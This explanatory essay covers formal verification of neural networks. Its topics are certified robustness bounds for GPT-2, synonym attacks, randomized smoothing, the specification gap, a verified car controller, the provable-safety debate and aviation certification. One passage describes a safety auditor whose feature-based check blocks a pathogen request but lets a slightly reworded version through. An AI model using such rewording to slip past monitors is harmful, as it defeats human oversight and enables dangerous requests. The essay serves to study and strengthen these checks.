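GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters in its smallest version. It reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10^94 different texts of 20 tokens. Nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of these. Verifiers usually work instead with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model, and let each number vary by up to some amount ε.

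Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this approach to show that GPT-2's most likely next token stays the same. Their method has three steps:

1. Approximate the whole network near the original text by a linear function, and add an allowance for the error.
2. Take the 20 tokens with the highest scores and check that the leader stays ahead of the other 19.
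3. Limit how far the network's final internal state can move, and check that none of the remaining 50,237 tokens can catch up.

Of the 50 texts tried at each distance, the method succeeded for 98% at ε = 0.0005, 92% at 0.001 and 40% at 0.002. Attack programs failed to change the next token for 100%, 96% and 90% at the same distances, so at the largest distance the method missed many texts that may well be robust.

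These results are not strict proofs, because Zhang and colleagues estimate the allowances in the first and third steps from sampled changes, and a sample can miss the worst case even though they multiply the estimates by a safety factor of 2. They still describe the results as sound, partly because a formula that needs no sampling could replace the estimate. But on a four-layer test network, that formula gave an allowance at least 75 times as large as the estimate, and for the twelve blocks of GPT-2 it would probably be too large to prove anything useful. Their attacks found no counterexample to any certified result, which is encouraging but limited evidence, as is a clean score on SoundnessBench.

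The distances are also very small. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, ε values between 0.001 and 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. If that holds for GPT-2, the permitted set contains no text other than the original, and the guarantee otherwise covers only embeddings that no user could produce by typing.

Real changes of wording have a much larger effect. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced one word in each test sentence with a synonym, and GPT-2's predicted next token changed in 21% of cases. Not all of these changes are errors, since a synonym can legitimately change what comes next. To cover such substitutions, they build for each word the smallest convex region that contains the embeddings of its synonyms. Together, the regions cover every combination of synonyms, which for ten words with five alternatives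 each means nearly ten million sentences.

These regions are difficult to carry through the model. Ladner and Althoff write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", so they bound each layer separately, starting from a set built around sampled inputs. To join the layers into one proof, they would have to show that every possible output of one block lies within the set assumed for the next. At one GPT-2 layer they examined, the assumed set was about five times too small. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes formal methods as limited to small networks so far, though it expects proofs of individual properties to become feasible for models with billions of parameters. That may happen, but a proof for GPT-2 that covers ordinary rewording would have to come first.

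### Proofs about what inspectors see

Verification can already help people who inspect language models. Inspectors often examine a simpler network, trained to imitate one part of the model using features that people can label. Ladner and Althoff give the example of a safety auditor who blocks a request because the active features concern growing a pathogen. When the request is slightly reworded, the active features concern workplace culture instead, and the auditor lets it through.

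When one word was changed to a synonym, one kind of stand-in for part of GPT-2 kept the equivalent of about 11 of its 20 strongest features on average, and another kind kept about 18. Some of this change is legitimate because GPT-2 itself responds to the new word, so a verifier was also used to prove a limit on how far the stand-in can differ from the part it imitates. The gap was substantial at every layer. Training the stand-in with the verifier in mind reduced the proved limit by about 90% at one layer, but even then only two or three of the top 20 features could be proved to stay there.

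Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in a published interpretation of GPT-2. Earlier researchers had given two first-layer components the same label because both respond to a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that each component's strongest focus stays on the same token under perturbations of up to ε = 0.0005. They succeeded on all 60 test sentences for the first component but on only one for the second. A failed proof doesn't establish that a component is unstable, but the first-layer bounds require no sampled allowance, and on a smaller model they nearly matched the attack results. An inspector who relied on the shared label would therefore probably overrate the second component's stability.

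### Questions for a claim about a large model

A reader who hears that someone has verified a network with a hundred million parameters can ask:

- How many of the inputs could change, and by how much?
- Does the permitted set contain any other input that could occur in practice?
- For what share of the inputs tried did the proof succeed?
- Does any bound depend on sampling?
- Does the result cover the whole model or one layer of it?
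- Did the verifier supply a certificate, and does the result allow for rounding on the deployed hardware?

For GPT-2, the first three questions are enough to show that the result is a long way from a guarantee about conversations.

### What sampling can establish

Some tools for large networks offer statistical guarantees instead of proofs. Suppose an engineer draws 10,000 inputs independently, runs the network on each and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%, so the engineer can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%.

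The main advantage of this calculation is that it is the same for a network of any size. But a rate of 0.03% would still mean 300 failures in a million uses, and the limit applies only to inputs drawn from the distribution the engineer sampled. Suppose the small network had a fault only within a square of inputs 0.01 on each side. A random input would land there once in 10,000 tries on average. A test of 10,000 random inputs would therefore miss the fault about 37% of the time, while someone who knew where the square was could trigger the fault at will.

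Randomized smoothing uses sampling to get a guarantee about every input within some distance. It replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one, which adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Moving the input slightly moves the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap so heavily that the share of each answer can't change much. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has probability p greater than 1/2, the smoothed answer stays the same within a straight-line distance of

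R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p.

At the input (0.9, 0.1), with σ = 0.1, the small network would output "far apart" for about 98.3% of noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.983) is about 2.12, so R is about 0.212, the same as the original network's true safe distance at that input. In practice, engineers have to estimate p from samples. If 9,830 of 10,000 copies produced that output, they could be 95% confident that p is at least 98.1%. This gives R = 0.207, nearly twice the 0.106 that the Dafny certifier's method gives for the same input.

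However, the guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it, so the deployed system must also answer by vote, which takes many runs per input. There is also up to a 5% chance that the sample was misleading. A record of the runs would be weaker evidence than a Farkas certificate. A checker could redo the arithmetic but, unless the procedure fixed the random numbers in advance, couldn't tell whether somebody had repeated the sampling until the result looked good.

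Researchers are extending both kinds of sampling to language models. *CertMoE* (2026) applies smoothing to models that use only some of their parts for each input. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the probability of rare unsafe outputs, which it distinguishes from proofs of robustness. For a chatbot with millions of ordinary users, a proof that the probability of harm is small might be more useful than a proof about embeddings that no typed input can produce. The proof about probability would be much less useful against a user who searches for the harmful cases.

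### A proof that misses the requirement

European Union law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks. The competition benchmark safeNLP turns this requirement into a property that a verifier can check. Its designers took such questions and generated variations by changing characters, words or whole sentences. A language model converted each variation into a list of numbers, reduced to 30 for the benchmark. The designers then drew the smallest box that contained all the variations of one question. The property holds if a small network, with 128 hidden neurons, classifies every point in the box as a question that requires disclosure.

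The chatbot can still break the law even if a verifier proves this property. A user might phrase the question in a way the designers didn't generate, so that its numbers fall outside every box. The program that converts sentences into numbers, which the proof doesn't cover, might handle an unusual spelling strangely. Or the small network might recognize the question correctly while the chatbot it is attached to still claims to be a person. The box may also be too large and contain points from unrelated questions. Forcing the network to accept those points would make the product worse even though it strengthened the theorem, much as happened with the robust digit classifiers.

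The difference between what a verifier proves and what people need is often called the specification gap. A better certificate does not narrow it, but people can measure part of it by writing new versions of the question without seeing the old ones and counting how many fall inside the boxes. If half fall outside, the proof covers about half of what users like the writers would type, however many boxes the verifier has checked.

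Organizers of an NII Shonan Meeting, a research workshop in Japan, listed writing formal specifications and verification at scale among the open problems for physical systems that use machine learning. The two problems interact because engineers tend to specify what verifiers can prove, and small changes to pixels or embeddings are easy to write down for any network.

### From a network to the system around it

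A requirement such as "the car stays on the road" concerns a whole system, and the network is one component. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, divide the proof of such a requirement into three parts:

1. The system is safe if its controller meets a condition stated in ordinary units, such as metres.
2. The controller meets that condition if the network meets a corresponding condition on the scaled numbers it receives and produces.
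3. This particular network meets the condition on scaled numbers.

A proof assistant is well suited to the first part but poorly suited to the third, since according to Daggitt and colleagues the largest networks verified entirely in a proof assistant have a few hundred neurons. Verifiers can handle far larger networks, but they can't be used to reason about roads and cars. There was no practical way to link the two, a problem Daggitt and colleagues call the embedding gap. Engineers usually write the condition separately for training, for the verifier and for the proof assistant, and judge informally that the versions agree.

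Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, pushed sideways by wind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 at each step, and a sensor reports the car's distance from the centre line to within 0.25. A small network receives the current reading s and the previous reading r, and returns a correction c to the car's sideways velocity. Daggitt and colleagues require that whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the centre,

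−1.25 < c + 2s − r < 1.25

This condition keeps the car on the road. Without a correction or a change in the wind, the car would move as far in the next step as it did in the last one, from r to s and then to 2s − r. If the readings are 1 and then 1.5, it is heading for 2, so the correction must lie between −3.25 and −0.75 to bring the predicted position within 1.25 metres of the centre. Sensor errors can put that prediction wrong by up to 0.75, since the current reading counts twice, and the wind can add 1. The car ends up less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, and the edge of the road is at 3 metres. Its next reading will then be within 3.25, so the same argument applies to every later step. Daggitt and colleagues proved this first part in Agda, another proof assistant.

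The network doesn't receive metres. Its inputs are scaled so that −4 becomes 0 and 4 becomes 1. If x0 and x1 are the scaled readings, then s = 8·x0 − 4 and r = 8·x1 − 4, and the condition fails on one side when

16·x0 − 8·x1 + c ≤ 2.75

with x0 and x1 between 0.09375 and 0.90625. This is one of the two queries that go to the verifier Marabou. Few people who read it would recognize a car leaving the road, and a slip in any of the numbers could go unnoticed. With Vehicle, an engineer writes the condition once, in metres. The program translates it into Marabou queries, into a form used to train the network, and into Agda for the proof about the car. A road engineer who knows nothing about machine learning can read the version in metres and object to it.

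The result still depends on Vehicle's translation, Marabou's UNSAT answers and the model of the car. If the wind speed can jump by 1.5, the proof does not show that the car stays on the road, which is again Fetzer's point about models and machines. But the assumption about the wind is now explicit, so people can compare it with measurements. The network is tiny next to GPT-2, with three layers and two inputs, but the theorem covers a property people want, that the car stays on the road.

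### The dispute over provable safety

Some researchers want guarantees of this kind for advanced AI in general. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof is the only dependable way to control AI systems more capable than people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, proposes a framework with three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects on it, and a verifier that supplies a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification. The framework also allows weaker guarantees, such as a limit on the probability of harm.

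The car fits the framework exactly. The equations for wind and steering are the world model, staying within 3 metres of the centre is the specification, and Marabou and Agda together are the verifier.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the method won't extend to the threats people worry about most. As in Fetzer's argument, the weak point is the match between the model and the world. To predict whether a molecule will harm people, for example, a model would have to represent human bodies in great detail, and nobody could measure the initial data it would need. More capable AI might produce longer proofs, but it wouldn't by itself supply those measurements.

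A model can be useful without predicting much. The car's model assumes only that the wind changes by at most 1, and the proof covers every such change. Cautious limits like this work well for mechanical systems, where engineers know roughly how strong a gust can be, but badly when nobody can list what might go wrong, as with the package registry in the July attack on Hugging Face. A model that included every possible failure might allow no useful behaviour.

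In *Provably Safe AI*, a later talk, Tegmark proposes instead to avoid the problem of modern networks' size by not deploying the most powerful ones. People would use them to discover algorithms, then have AI write those algorithms as ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets a specification. The proof may be far too long to read, but he says a proof checker needs only 300 lines of Python. He reports that AI systems now prove 96% of a set of existing programs correct, up from 68% a year earlier. When they had to write both the code and the proof, they succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny.

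This is a good answer to the worry that nobody can read the proofs, and it avoids the need to verify billions of weights. But it mostly doesn't address Dickson's objection. Verified code for flying a rocket still depends on a model of the rocket, and the success rates measure whether code meets a specification, not whether the specification is right. Tegmark also conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, they will be able to turn a larger share of what they have learned into code. He offers no evidence, and recognizing a pedestrian is an obvious hard case.

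Dickson seems right about open-ended systems acting among people, at least for now. His argument is much weaker for components with a few physical inputs and a requirement that engineers can state, and these are the components certifiers have shown interest in.

### What aviation certifiers accept

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, relies on people being able to read the code. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement, so that a reviewer can see why any given line is there. A weight of 0.37 in a trained network has no such explanation. Reviewers could read the program that multiplies the weights, but it would be almost the same for a good network and a dangerous one.

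Statistical testing can't easily supply the missing evidence. For failures that would destroy an airliner, the usual target is a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. By the earlier calculation, showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion failure-free hours. This is one reason software standards require evidence about how people developed and checked a program rather than a measured failure rate.

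Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, contributed a more modest example to the competition. It consists of three networks that estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last, from a few hundred sensor values recorded over time. They have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the company's description of three kinds of property:

- **Robustness:** the estimate stays close to its original value when between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by between 5% and 40%.
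- **Monotonicity:** the estimate moves in the expected direction when inputs shift by between 5% and 20%.
- **If-then:** when the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in a given range.

The robustness and monotonicity properties hold only around chosen test points. A network that always answered "500 hours" would be perfectly robust, and it would pass a monotonicity test that only forbids movement in the wrong direction. The if-then properties could reveal the problem, but only if an engineer who knows the part can state in advance what range is reasonable.

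Collins Aerospace regards checks of correctness and robustness as a crucial step towards showing that a network has no unintended functions. *ForMuLA* (2023), its joint report with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), examines how formal methods could support the approval of machine learning. EASA calls its approach "learning assurance". Its 2024 concept paper, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, replaces the tracing of individual lines of code with objectives for the data, the training process and the trained model. People still have to define the system's permitted operating conditions, judge whether the data represent those conditions, and justify the requirements. A proof of robustness can serve as evidence for one of the many objectives.

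Aviation rules already set conditions for using formal proofs. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets analysis replace some reviews and tests if developers justify the soundness of the method and the assumptions behind the analysis. They still have to run tests on the target computer. If a proof about a network assumed exact arithmetic, someone would also have to show that the result holds for the arithmetic the target computer uses.

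The rules on tools also give a practical reason to prefer certificates. If a tool replaces a human check and nobody verifies its output, the tool needs qualification, which means evidence that it is fit for that use. If a verifier returns only an UNSAT verdict, the whole verifier would need qualification. If a separate checker confirms every certificate, a developer could reasonably argue that only the checker needs it, which would leave reviewers more time for the requirements.
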